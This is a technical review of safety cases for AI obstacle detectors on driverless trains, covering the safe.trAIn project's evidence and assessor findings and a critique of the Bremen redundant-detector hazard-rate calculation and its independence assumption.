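This work does not yet supply a pass mark for obstacle detection. The group's main experiment used 25 simulated runs into Newcastle to predict the driver's next use of power or brake. Giving more weight to the information that matters at each stage of the journey raised prediction accuracy from 65–75 per cent to about 80 per cent when the train was cruising. A railway professional who knew the route helped set those weights, and the group then tuned them for the best results, so the gain may be smaller on another line.

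## The safe.trAIn safety case for a driverless regional train

The safe.trAIn project set a target of 1 per cent for its obstacle detector's probability of failure on demand. It also had to work out what kind of argument could persuade an assessor that a learned system meets such a target. Siemens led the project, and its fifteen partners included the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, the Fraunhofer research organisation, two universities, several software companies and the standards bodies DIN and VDE. Three inspection companies also took part, and two of them, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, helped draw up the criteria for the safety case and then assessed it.

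Zeller and Schnitzer describe the result as an example safety case that covers only certain functions and AI-specific aspects. In TÜV Rheinland's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) adds that missing test data delayed the work. The final safety case was not ready until shortly before the end of the project, which the partners extended by three months to make up for the delay.

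### The perception system

In the design Zeller presented, the train carries lidar, cameras and a satellite positioning receiver. Three detectors look for objects: a conventional program without AI, a learned object detector, and a learned detector for people and large objects. A learned track detector marks the rails in the camera image, and a digital map shows where the line runs. A fusion component combines the results, and the software then decides which objects are obstacles.

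Errors in the track detector can be as dangerous as missed obstacles. If it places the rails too far to the left, the system may classify a person standing between the actual rails as beside the track, even though the person detector has found that person.

### Five lines of argument

Zeller divides the safety argument into five "pillars":

1. Process: the developers follow a development process adapted to perception software and keep records of it.
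2. Redundancy: detectors that work in different ways make up for one another's faults and misses.
3. Understanding: experts examine whether the system gives the right results for the right reasons.
4. Testing: the partners test the system on real and simulated data until they reach an acceptable coverage.
5. Monitoring: during operation, monitors watch for unfamiliar inputs and for changes in the surroundings.

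According to Zeller, the pillars have to balance, and each can compensate for weaknesses in the others. This is plausible, but Zeller gives no rule for how much extra testing makes up for a network that nobody can explain. The pillars can also fail together. If the developers never thought of snow, it will probably be missing from the training data, the simulated tests and the experts' questions.

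Redundancy is the pillar most directly connected to the target because it is meant to reduce the rate of missed obstacles to an acceptable level. It is also where the result differs most from the plan. Röhrig reports that the project considered dissimilar paths through the system but did not concretely implement them, and that it is unclear whether the combined components perform better than the single ones. Zeller's diagram is therefore best read as a design whose benefit the project did not demonstrate.

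Fraunhofer developed a monitoring method called PROWL, which compares each part of an image with stored examples of objects the train is expected to encounter and flags anything else as unknown.

### Saliency maps and concepts

Nobody can trace how a network gets from an image to its output, and Zeller accepts that a full explanation is not feasible. The project used two partial methods instead.

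A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's output. Developers keep only the pixels above a chosen threshold and compare this salient region with the track as marked by hand. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if the track fills 10,000 pixels, the salient region fills 8,000 and they share 6,000, the union is 12,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.5.

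It is hard to say whether 0.5 is a good score, because a network may rightly rely on things other than the rails, such as the ballast or the masts beside the line, and because the score changes with the chosen level of influence. Zeller presents the method only as a baseline for further development and a way to start discussion. Röhrig found such maps unconvincing as evidence because assessing them depends heavily on subjective interpretation.

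The other method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), tests whether the network uses concepts that people recognise. To test the concept "sleepers", developers collect pictures of sleepers and unrelated pictures, run both groups through the network, and find the direction in its internal activity that best separates the two groups. The TCAV score is the share of track images for which shifting the internal activity slightly in that direction increases the network's confidence that the image shows a track.

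Zeller reports that the network had learned all the basic concepts tested for the track. When the partners tested "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail", they found both concepts in one layer of the network, with identical scores for the class "obstacle". Zeller concludes that this class responds to a common context. That is good if the context is something standing on the rails, but not if it is some feature of the places where the obstacle pictures were taken, and the score does not show which it is. If a concept is missing, developers can retrain the network with pictures that contain it, which the project tried. However, TCAV takes a lot of computing power and does not work with every model, and there is no clear guidance on which scores are high enough.

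In Fraunhofer's final report on the project, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues (2025) explain that the partners began with very few explainability metrics. Fraunhofer therefore analysed four more methods and surveyed the partners about which would be most useful. Each had drawbacks. A human-readable decision tree performed much worse than the network it would replace. SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the answer, is slow and relies on an additional model that is itself hard to explain. Weiß and colleagues also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough to demonstrate a property such as explainability.

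### Testing and the person detector

The tests first check the quality of the data, then the single model, the component and finally the complete perception software, which runs in a simulated environment called the virtual test field. The partners also had recordings from a railway test site near Berlin, but these contained only two people, far too few to test a person detector.

Fraunhofer therefore evaluated a development version of the person detector on RailSem19, a public collection of railway images. The detector found 849 of the 4,995 people in the test images, a recall of 17 per cent, and made only 69 false reports.

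This result does not show how far the finished system was from the 99 per cent target, because the model was still under development and many of the people were tiny in the image or stood in busy streets away from the line. But distance does not explain all the misses. In some pictures the detector found one person and missed another standing next to them, and in some scenes it found nobody. Weiß and colleagues suggest that the project might exclude inner-city areas from the operational design domain (ODD). That would make the claim easier to support, but a regional train would not be very useful if it could not enter cities.

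The analysts also assumed that the detector should not miss anyone 36 pixels tall in the image but may miss people under 30 pixels. These thresholds effectively set how far away it should detect people. A camera 4,000 pixels wide can have a field of view of only about 21 degrees if a person 1.7 metres tall is to appear 30 pixels tall at 600 metres. With a wider lens, the same rule would allow the detector to ignore people much closer to the train.

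Fraunhofer turned this inspection into a metric for the safety case. The metric is the number of hours analysts spent examining the network divided by the number they were expected to need, but it is set to zero if they find an unacceptable weakness. This version of the detector scored zero. A score of one would have shown that competent people searched for long enough and found no unacceptable weakness, which is useful evidence but doesn't measure how often the detector fails.

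A more systematic method looks for groups of people whom the detector misses unusually often. CLIP, a general model trained on captioned images, labels each person in the test images by attributes such as age, sex and clothing. An algorithm then searches combinations of up to four attributes for such groups. This could have revealed the problem with the construction worker in SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system described earlier. But CLIP's labels are unreliable for subtle features on real images, so the method may miss some weaknesses and report others that do not exist.

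### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

The most detailed part of the argument belongs to the process pillar. An AI safety concern is an AI-specific weakness, such as wrong labels or poor robustness, that may harm the safety of the system. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose dealing with such concerns in four steps:

1. List the concerns. The team starts from published lists, removes anything that does not apply and adds any new concern that it discovers. Problems with synthetic data, for example, matter only if the developers use synthetic data.
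2. Break each concern down into goals. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a team can measure how well a network copes with raindrops on the lens.
3. Set a verifiable requirement for each goal, a condition with a yes-or-no outcome that decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Many requirements compare a measurement with a threshold. Others rely on judgement. For poor design choices, the requirement could be that at least *n* independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for the design.
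4. Apply metrics and mitigation measures at the right stage of the life cycle. If a requirement is not met, the developers correct the problem and measure again until it is.

The result is a large table. Each row links a concern to a component, a life-cycle stage, a requirement and a measure, so an assessor can filter for all rows about data collection, for example.

The repetition in step 4 could overfit the network to the test images. AMLAS requires the verification data to be kept from the developers to prevent this. The Landscape lists inappropriate data splitting as a concern, and a maker would have to use that entry to impose a similar rule.

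### The track detector as an example

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the method with the track detector, which labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 otherwise. They measure its performance by mean IoU, the average overlap between the predicted and the true track. Below, *P*(*F*, *D*) is the mean IoU of a network *F* on a set of images *D*.

#### Wrong labels

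The network learns from images in which people or software have marked the track. Networks can often learn well despite random mistakes in these labels, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous. For example, if one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the network learns an inconsistent definition of a track.

Schnitzer and colleagues set three goals for labelling: the process must ensure accurate labels, someone must check the labels and their effect on performance, and software should find suspicious labels automatically. For the first goal, they require guidelines and a test of the annotators' knowledge. For the second, they require a human inspector to review more than *x* per cent of the labels.

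They also propose an experiment. The developers train one copy of the network, *F*₁, on accurate labels and another, *F*₂, on labels that they have deliberately made worse. They then compare both on a separate test set *T* with accurate labels. The requirement is

|*P*(*F*₁, *T*) − *P*(*F*₂, *T*)| ≤ ε₁

A small difference suggests that labelling errors of this kind do little harm. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the result applies to the onboard network only if the developers train it in the same way. The result also covers only errors that someone thought to introduce. If every annotator misreads the guidelines in the same way, the supposedly accurate labels contain the mistake too, and the experiment cannot reveal it.

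The automatic check uses confident learning, which estimates how observed labels relate to the true ones and gives each labelled image a score. Any image that scores below a threshold *v*₁ must be corrected by a person or removed.

#### Synthetic images

Real pictures of people in front of trains are rare, so developers add simulated ones. The danger is that the network behaves differently on the two, a problem known as the reality gap. The obvious test is to compare its performance on real and synthetic images:

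|*P*(*F*, real) − *P*(*F*, synthetic)| ≤ ε₂

Schnitzer and colleagues do not consider this sufficient, because the result depends heavily on which images the team compares. They add a test of the network's internal activity. The developers record how strongly the neurons in selected layers respond to each image and calculate the distance Δ between the distributions *A* for real and synthetic images:

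Δ(*A*(real), *A*(synthetic)) ≤ ε₃

If the distance is too large, the synthetic images are questionable even when the performance looks similar.

Both tests need real images that match the synthetic ones in weather, objects and other respects. Developers can get these for ordinary scenes, but there may be no real images of a child on the track at dusk, which is why they simulated that scene. A team can therefore show that the gap between real and synthetic images is small in ordinary scenes, but must assume that it is also small in rare and dangerous ones, where it matters more.

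#### Robustness

The network should keep working when conditions get worse. Schnitzer and colleagues derive six kinds of disturbance from the ODD: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion. For each condition *i*, the developers create a set of images *Dᵢ*, usually by altering real pictures, and the network has to reach a separate threshold:

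*P*(*F*, *Dᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ* for every *i*

Setting a threshold for each condition prevents good results in sunshine from hiding bad ones in fog. The thresholds do not cover combinations such as fog at night unless the team adds them as conditions. The list of conditions may be incomplete, so Schnitzer and colleagues also want the team to search for unknown conditions that cause the network to make errors, and to set another threshold for its performance on the images from that search.

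The artificial fog has to resemble real fog, so the evidence about robustness depends on the evidence about synthetic data. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, which matters because the project could not show that it had dealt with synthetic data.

### What the score leaves out and who sets the thresholds

Mean IoU is convenient but reflects the hazard poorly because it treats missing and extra track alike. Marking too little track can cause the system to miss an obstacle, while marking too much mainly causes false alarms.

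IoU also gives very little weight to distant track. On straight, level track, the rails in the image form a triangle that narrows to a point on the horizon, and the area beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the visible track begins 10 metres from the camera, everything beyond 100 metres makes up only 1 per cent of its area. A detector that marks the first 100 metres perfectly and nothing after that would have an IoU of 0.99, yet the system would detect obstacles far too late for the train to stop. A requirement for the track detector would therefore need a separate score for each range of distances.

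The published thresholds do not settle what is good enough, because Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for *x*, *n*, ε or *v*. They explain that no value suits every application and leave the choice to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. Suppose *F*₁ reaches a mean IoU of 0.90 and *F*₂ reaches 0.87. The labels pass if the team has chosen ε₁ = 0.05 and fail if it has chosen 0.02, and the method does not show which value keeps the train safe.

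This caution is reasonable because, as Zeller and Schnitzer note, it may be impossible to determine clearly how a single concern affects the safety of the whole system. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a single component could create false confidence, and they want experts to discuss and document whether the evidence is adequate. But verifiable requirements were meant to replace such discussions with a yes or a no. Weiß and colleagues report that the project could judge the metrics' contribution to the safety case only qualitatively, because nobody had defined thresholds for them. Röhrig found the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds unconvincing, among other things.

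A manufacturer could try to derive a threshold from the top down by simulating the complete system, gradually degrading the track detector's output, and recording when the train begins to miss obstacles. This would connect the mean IoU with the 1 per cent target, but the simulation would have to be shown to match reality, which brings back the problem of synthetic data.

### The outcome for the 22 concerns

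Zeller and Schnitzer list 22 concerns for the driverless train and describe how a manufacturer can deal with each. The table groups the concerns by the main kind of evidence.

| Outcome | Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement or testing (9) | AI-related hardware issues (5), discriminative data bias (8), inaccurate labels (9), insufficient data representation (10), inappropriate data splitting (11), over- and underfitting (14), lack of explainability (15), lack of robustness (17), operational data issues (20) | Data-quality metrics, training curves, robustness tests, explainability evaluations, tests on the target hardware, field trials |
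| Process records (8) | Inadequate specification of the ODD (1), inadequate planning of performance requirements (2), insufficient documentation (3), inappropriate transparency (4), untrustworthy data source (6), missing data understanding (7), poor design choices (13), integration issues (19) | Reviews, development records, a user manual, established software practice |
| Mitigation not shown (4) | Problems with synthetic data (12), unreliability in corner cases (16), uncertainty (18), data drift (21) | None that was sufficient |
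| Irrelevant (1) | Concept drift (22) | An argument that obstacles will not change significantly |

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for the seventeen concerns in the first two rows, but they do not report that the obstacle detector passed a threshold on each one. People also have to interpret the output of some methods. For example, the data-quality tool QI² draws three-dimensional histograms that show how regular the data are, and an expert has to decide whether they look acceptable.

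The four failures have different causes. For synthetic data, the reality gap can be measured, and there is a theoretical argument for handling it. But Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that convincingly shows that the gap is harmless, and safe.trAIn could not show this either.

Corner cases are rare or extreme situations within the ODD. A manufacturer has to find them, show that the network performs well enough on them, and reliably detect during operation when the train meets a situation that was not part of the training. The project lacked sufficient methods for this.

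According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the project did not address uncertainty. A manufacturer would have to deal with noise in the input, gaps in what the network has learned and inputs from outside the intended domain, and would need a reliable monitor on the train. Zeller's presentation describes the uncertainty calculation as partly implemented in the fusion component, but this does not yet show that the calculation works.

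Data drift means that the inputs change over time, for example when operators introduce new vehicles or vegetation grows along the line. The train would need a monitor that detects such changes, and any loss of performance, in real time. Published methods exist, but the project had not applied them to its own case.

Concept drift means that the correct answer for a given input changes. Zeller and Schnitzer exclude it because people will not evolve noticeably during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for people, but a railway could change its rules about which objects a train must stop for. The old labels would then be wrong, so the operator would have to review the exclusion whenever the rules change.

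Counting solved concerns is a poor way to judge how nearly complete the safety case is, because the four of the 22 concerns that remain open affect a large part of the argument. The testing pillar relies on a virtual test field, whose results have little value if the simulation does not match reality. The monitoring pillar relies on detecting unfamiliar situations and drift. The table lists robustness as a concern that measurement can settle, but much of that measurement uses altered images.

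### Does mitigating every concern make the detector safe?

Zeller and Schnitzer write that to demonstrate that the obstacle detector is safe, the project has to show that all AI safety concerns are sufficiently mitigated. A safety case also needs the reverse inference, that the detector is safe if the developers have dealt with every concern, and this does not follow. A team could use excellent labels, a sensible network and thorough documentation and still build a detector that misses one person in twenty, because people far away are hard to see. Conversely, a detector trained on somewhat careless labels might miss only one in two hundred.

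Schnitzer and colleagues largely accept this. They state that their method gives no universal guarantee of safety and does not estimate the probability of harm. In their view, it increases confidence in the safety case, of which it is only one part. The probability of harm then has to be estimated from the tests. This division is sensible, but it makes the safety case depend heavily on the tests, and Röhrig was not convinced that they were representative or statistically significant.

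#### Is the list complete?

Zeller and Schnitzer do not say that it is. They defend starting from a published list because it reflects current knowledge and resembles the way engineers already identify hazards. The list also seems to have changed during the project, since Weiß and colleagues number data drift 23 and the list in the later paper has only 22 entries.

The assessors TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD both criticise the project for not examining whether the software tools used to create the networks were suitable. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the summary of its final report, explains that tools matter more here than usual because they carry out the training that gives a network its behaviour, and because tool errors that cause faults in the product are harder to discover. Röhrig adds that many of these tools belong to T3, the class of tools whose errors can end up in the finished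 software.

None of the 22 concerns is explicitly about tools. A team could try to cover them under integration or documentation, but a separate entry would make them much harder to overlook. The omission is easy to repair, since the Landscape allows for such extensions. But it shows that a project with sixteen partners and a list based on the literature can leave out something that experienced assessors consider essential.

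#### Excluding deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack uses a pattern designed to make a network give a wrong answer. The pattern might be a change to the pixels or something placed in the scene. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude such attacks from the robustness requirements, and the corresponding requirement is only for a written justification approved by a team of experts.

They give two reasons. The system's risk analysis rated as negligible the likelihood that somebody would create such a pattern to take control of the train's behaviour, and researchers still disagree about whether it is worth training networks to resist attacks. The second reason concerns the available defences rather than the danger, and the risk from an attack is higher if no defence works well.

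The argument from likelihood is stronger. Without knowing anything about neural networks, someone who wants to harm a train can already put a heavy object on the track at night, when a driver would see it too late. However, a whole fleet would probably run the same network, so a pattern that works against one train could work against all of them, and anybody could copy it once it became known. An estimate of likelihood made before the trains enter service may therefore become outdated, and the maker would have to repeat it when circumstances change.

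### What the assessors concluded

TÜV NORD reports that the obstacle detector did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. A train braking at 1 m/s² with no reaction time can stop within that distance from about 125 km/h. Röhrig also judges the detection performance insufficient after the first tests and calls the safety case unconvincing in many respects, possibly because the project had limited resources and data.

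Both assessors nevertheless think that the method is suitable in principle, but that a maker would have to apply it more completely and thoroughly, above all in proving that the measures work as claimed. Both companies were partners in the project, so their criticism carries more weight than their praise. No detector has yet passed the whole procedure, so nobody knows whether more thorough work would be enough.

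The assessors also had to change the form of the safety case. Under EN 50129, section 2 of the technical safety report shows that the system works correctly when nothing is broken, and section 3 deals with the effects of faults. A learned component fits neither section well, because its errors are systematic but engineers can uncover them only by testing. The project therefore added a "section 2½" about the uncertain behaviour of learned components.

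Developers may be unable to remove some dangerous errors found in testing, because they have only limited control over what a network learns and retraining it to correct one mistake may cause others. A railway would then have to accept a system with known dangerous errors on the grounds that they are rare enough. Röhrig warns that it is hard to infer the error rate in real operation from the rate measured in tests.

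With conventional software, an assessor mainly checks whether the maker has followed the rules. Röhrig expects the assessment of learned components to rely much more on an expert's judgement of the particular application. The outcome will then depend heavily on the assessor, and a maker will have to work through a successful argument again before reusing it for another system.

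## Redundant detectors for a freight train: the Bremen hazard-rate calculation

The safe.trAIn partners hoped that different kinds of detectors would make up for one another's misses, but they did not show how much this would help. A group led from the University of Bremen tried to calculate the benefit for a driverless freight train (GoA 4) that runs at up to 120 km/h on ordinary lines, where people and cars can get onto the track. The group concludes that cameras alone could keep missed obstacles below 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if each detector misses one obstacle in 25. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the detectors make their mistakes independently.

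### One train, two sets of standards

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) describes a train controller designed in 2022. Information passes from the sensors through perception, planning, prediction and control to the brakes and motors. In the safety-critical part of this chain, only perception uses learned components, and the later stages follow fixed rules. If an obstacle is far away, the train slows down to give it time to move away. If the obstacle stays, the train stops. If it is too close for the ordinary brakes, the controller applies the emergency brakes. Engineers can specify these rules completely before the train enters service, so the rule-based stages can be certified under EN 50128 and EN 50129 like existing train protection.

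For perception, Peleska and colleagues turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Most of its examples come from road vehicles, but its authors intended it for any autonomous system. It covers the safety case itself, risk assessment, encounters with people, the development process, data, testing and tools. Its section on autonomy, which matters most here, requires three things of the maker:

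1. Identify the hazards that autonomy creates and a measure against each.
2. Define the operational design domain (ODD) and what it implies for safety.
3. Show for every link in the chain how it contributes to the hazards and how the design keeps the risk acceptable.

For the first task, the Bremen group names five dangerous errors. The train's systems could report no obstacle when there is one, no position error when the position is wrong, no passengers at the doors when some are still boarding, no restrictive signal when one is visible, or no malfunction when something is broken. For the second, the group considers the ODD complete because the interlocking only sends trains onto permitted track. This argument covers where the train goes, but not conditions such as fog or darkness.

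The third task is the hardest for a learned detector. Its maker has to show acceptable rates of missed obstacles and false alarms, diverse data, and stable answers when an image changes slightly. The detector must also be right for the right reasons. If a network recognises a hat only because a face is underneath, the correct answer counts as an error under UL 4600, since the network might not recognise a hat on a table.

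UL 4600 sets no hazard rate, so the Bremen group uses a railway limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, which is the strictest level in the ATO-Risk study. The group justifies this choice by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. This is true of the people on board, but a person on a level crossing is in the same danger from either train. The group would keep a driver in the cab of trains carrying dangerous goods.

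No European railway rule obliges an authority to accept a safety case based on UL 4600. Peleska and colleagues judge that freight and metro trains of this design are certifiable today, but no authority has tested that judgement. They exclude high-speed trains because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection above 120 km/h.

### Two channels and a voter

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) first presented the hazard-rate calculation. The calculation's basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera and image-processing software. One channel uses a neural network. The other preferably uses conventional image processing without AI, although a second, differently trained network is also allowed.

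A voter compares the outputs of the two channels. It reports a clear track only if both channels do, and an obstacle as soon as either finds one. If both find an obstacle but at different distances, the voter uses the shorter one. If the outputs conflict for some time, it also reports a fault.

The group calls this arrangement "2-out-of-2" because the train may continue only if two results match. Other safety engineers would call it "1-out-of-2" because one channel is enough to stop the train. The same design can look very cautious or rather careless depending on the convention, so a safety case has to state which one it uses.

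### Step 1: the fault tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here the event is a report of "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. The two main causes are the voter mishandling a disagreement between the channels and both channels failing at once. Both channels could fail because of their cameras, communication links or image processing.

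Gleirscher and colleagues then remove most systematic faults from the tree by assuming that conventional hardware and software contain none if they meet SIL 4. CENELEC's software standard doesn't support this assumption, since it states that there is no known way to prove fairly complex software free of faults. The tree still includes random hardware failures and the image-processing software's tendency to miss certain obstacles.

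### Step 2: looking for unknown misses

The next step estimates how often a channel misses an obstacle, and whether it misses some kinds of obstacle without anyone knowing. The method groups images by how the network treats them. If every possible image were a point on a map, with land where the network reports an obstacle and sea where it does not, the land would form separate islands, and each island would be one class. The classes need not match human categories such as "person" or "car".

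The test for unknown classes uses the coupon collector's problem. A collector has to open about 225 packets on average to complete a set of 50 equally common picture cards. By the same arithmetic as for the 299 obstacle encounters, a collector who has opened about 300 packets without seeing a 51st card can be fairly confident that it does not exist or appears in fewer than one packet in a hundred.

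In the railway version, each test image corresponds to a packet and each class to a card. The testers draw obstacle images at random until they have covered every known class, and repeat this many times. They then add an imaginary class of missed obstacles and calculate how many more draws they would need to almost certainly find it. If those draws reveal no new class, they conclude that the list of classes is complete, at the chosen level of confidence. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and the testers start again.

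In the later report, Peleska and colleagues replace the coupon-collector formula with computer simulations, which they find easier. They report that a test that simply counts misses needs about 370,000 obstacle images to measure a 4 per cent miss rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. The version that covers the classes needs about 450,000. They prefer it because simply counting misses does not show whether the images have exercised all parts of the network.

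These numbers are manageable, but successive video frames again do not count as independent images. The Bremen group expects that developers will have to alter or synthesise many images to reach the total, which introduces the gap between real and synthetic data that safe.trAIn could not close. The test also cannot reveal that the network misses something absent from the image collection, such as fallen overhead wires, however many images the testers draw.

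In the group's worked example, an unknown class could still make up one obstacle in 100,000. Peleska and colleagues consider this acceptable. For a single channel that already misses 4 per cent of obstacles, the unknown class makes no practical difference. But if every channel missed this class and the train met two obstacles a day, the class alone would cause 2/24 × 10⁻⁵ = 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, eight times the limit.

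### Step 3: testing for independence

The channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, and no link between them. Bad weather can still affect both cameras and cause a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent channels fail for the same reason. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect the problem. In dense fog, successive images look the same and show no shapes, and heavy snow looks like random noise. The module then reports a fault and the train makes an emergency stop. Thin fog is harder to detect because it can hide a person 400 metres away while leaving nearby shapes visible.

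Both channels might still interpret images in a similar way. To check, the group uses an algorithm that finds the pixels responsible for each answer. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. The testers record these pixels for both channels for all test images, then apply a chi-squared test, a standard statistical check for whether two quantities are related. If the two channels' pixels are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

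If the test finds no relation, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently. They can then multiply the two miss rates.

### Steps 4 and 5: the Markov model and the final rate

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states with a rate for each change from one state to another. In this model, the module receives an image, processes it in both channels, passes on the results and votes, and something can go wrong at each stage. A program called a model checker calculates the chance that the module reports a clear track, without a fault warning, although an obstacle is present. The two channels' miss rates are variables in the model, so better figures can replace the assumed ones later.

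Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. This figure comes from published studies of image classification, not from tests of these detectors on a railway. The result for one module is 0.0016 (0.04 × 0.04). They confirm that sensor and voter faults play no significant role at this level.

To get an hourly rate, the paper assumes that a train meets an obstacle or receives degraded images twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. It gives a hazard rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but 2/24 × 0.0016 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The printed figure is close to the rate for one such event a day. The December 2023 report has the correct value, and the error does not affect the final result.

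Another set of figures is doubtful. For miss rates between 2 and 10 per cent per channel, the product should range from 0.0004 to 0.01. The paper gives a range of 0.0016 to 0.005, and the later report gives 0.0001 to 0.005. The model includes degraded images as well as obstacles, which may account for part of the difference.

A single module's hazard rate is more than a thousand times the limit, so the fifth step combines three modules. A second voter lets the train continue only if all three report a clear track, and brakes as soon as they disagree. The table gives the recalculated rates for this arrangement and some simpler ones, assuming independence throughout.

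| Arrangement | Chance of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module of two channels | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules, both must report a clear track | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules, all must report a clear track | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit | | 10⁻⁷ |

The rate for three modules matches the published one and is almost 300 times lower than the limit. However, it leaves out the final voter, so it cannot be the rate for the complete system. A voter built to SIL 4 could fail dangerously up to 10⁻⁸ times an hour, about thirty times the rate calculated for the detectors, and the total would still be within the limit. Peleska and colleagues suggest making the voter redundant too, but leave this to future work.

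This approach lets a manufacturer justify a failure rate too low to test directly by testing a much higher one. Demonstrating 10⁻⁷ failures per hour directly would take about 30 million hours without a failure, while demonstrating a miss rate of 4 per cent takes a few hundred thousand images. The calculation gets from the second figure to the first by multiplication, which is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent.

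### How much sharing the limit allows

Suppose that 1 per cent of the obstacles one module misses are also missed by the other two, for whatever reason. The rate is then

2/24 × 0.0016 × 0.01 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is thirteen times the limit and about 4,000 times the published result. To stay within 10⁻⁷, the shared fraction can be at most 0.075 per cent, or about one miss in 1,300. Full independence would make it one in about 390,000.

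Engineers who design redundant hardware often allow for this with a "beta factor", the fraction of a channel's failures that affect all channels at once. Guidance in IEC 61508 leads to values of roughly 1 to 10 per cent for sensors, but these values cover only random hardware failures in equipment designed to be separate. The Bremen calculation has no such factor for missed obstacles.

The allowance depends on how often obstacles appear, and two a day seems high for most trains. If a maker could prove a rate of one obstacle in 1,000 hours, the three modules could share up to 6 per cent of their misses, which would leave much more room for common causes. But the figure of two a day also includes degraded images, which may be far more frequent than obstacles and are likely to affect all the cameras together.

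Measuring the shared fraction directly would take one train as long as demonstrating the hourly rate directly. If the train meets two obstacles a day, all three modules may jointly miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss.

Trial operation also reveals little about how often detectors miss the same obstacle. Europe's Rail reports that the train in the Dutch trial of driverless stabling recognised buffer stops and other trains and consistently kept the required 15 metres away. Any reasonable detector should find objects of that size at low speed, but the obstacles that matter here are those that are hard for several detectors to find.

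### Different pixels, same mistake

The independence test compares the reasons for the channels' answers, but the calculation requires their errors to be independent. Channels that recognise people for different reasons can still fail for the same reason. For example, one channel may recognise people by their legs and the other by their head and shoulders, but both can miss a person in dark clothing at dusk because the whole figure barely stands out from the background.

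The test may also reject good detectors. If a car is on the left of the image, two working channels will both rely on pixels there. As the car's position changes from image to image, their explanations will change together simply because both channels respond to the same obstacle. A more useful test would first control for the obstacle's position. Even then, finding no significant relation would not prove that none exists, particularly if the test images contain few difficult cases.

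Research on image classifiers provides some support for the idea behind the test. According to *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), networks that share many internal features also tend to make the same mistakes. But among networks with few features in common, the proportion of shared mistakes varied widely. Using different features therefore makes independent errors more plausible but does not guarantee them.

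Examining the errors themselves is simpler. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines independence as zero correlation between the classifiers' errors on the items of each class. A railway could apply this definition to its labelled test images. If two channels each miss 4 per cent of 10,000 obstacles, they should both miss about 16 by chance. If they both miss 40, the module's true miss rate is 0.004, not the 0.0016 obtained by multiplying the separate rates. This would be a good check on a single module, but 10,000 obstacles are far too few to establish the joint miss rate of all three.

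### Evidence from programs and networks

Software engineers encountered this problem long before neural networks became common. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. Across a million test cases, several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

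Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a theoretical explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. The same reasoning applies to obstacles. If one obstacle in a thousand is hard to see, and each of the six channels independently misses half of these, all six miss a hard obstacle with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. At two obstacles a day, this adds 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ missed obstacles per hour, again thirteen times the limit. Each channel's average miss rate hardly changes, so testing the channels separately would not reveal the problem.

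*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows how strongly difficulty can vary between inputs. It reports on 60,000 separate training runs with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one case, 64 per cent of the networks misclassified the same photograph, so six networks picked at random would all get it wrong about 7 per cent of the time. These networks differed only through chance in training, so the Bremen channels should have less in common. Still, the experiment shows that retraining a network is not enough to make its errors independent.

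More recent evidence comes mainly from language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models tested gave wrong answers to the same 1.6 per cent of questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have coincided across all 15 on only about 0.003 per cent of questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found positively correlated errors in at least 89 per cent of 498 pairwise comparisons of models on one dataset. Choosing the second model from a different family changed the result by less than one percentage point.

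*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to agree more often on wrong answers. If the same happened with detectors, improving each channel would reduce joint misses by less than multiplying the channels' miss rates suggests.

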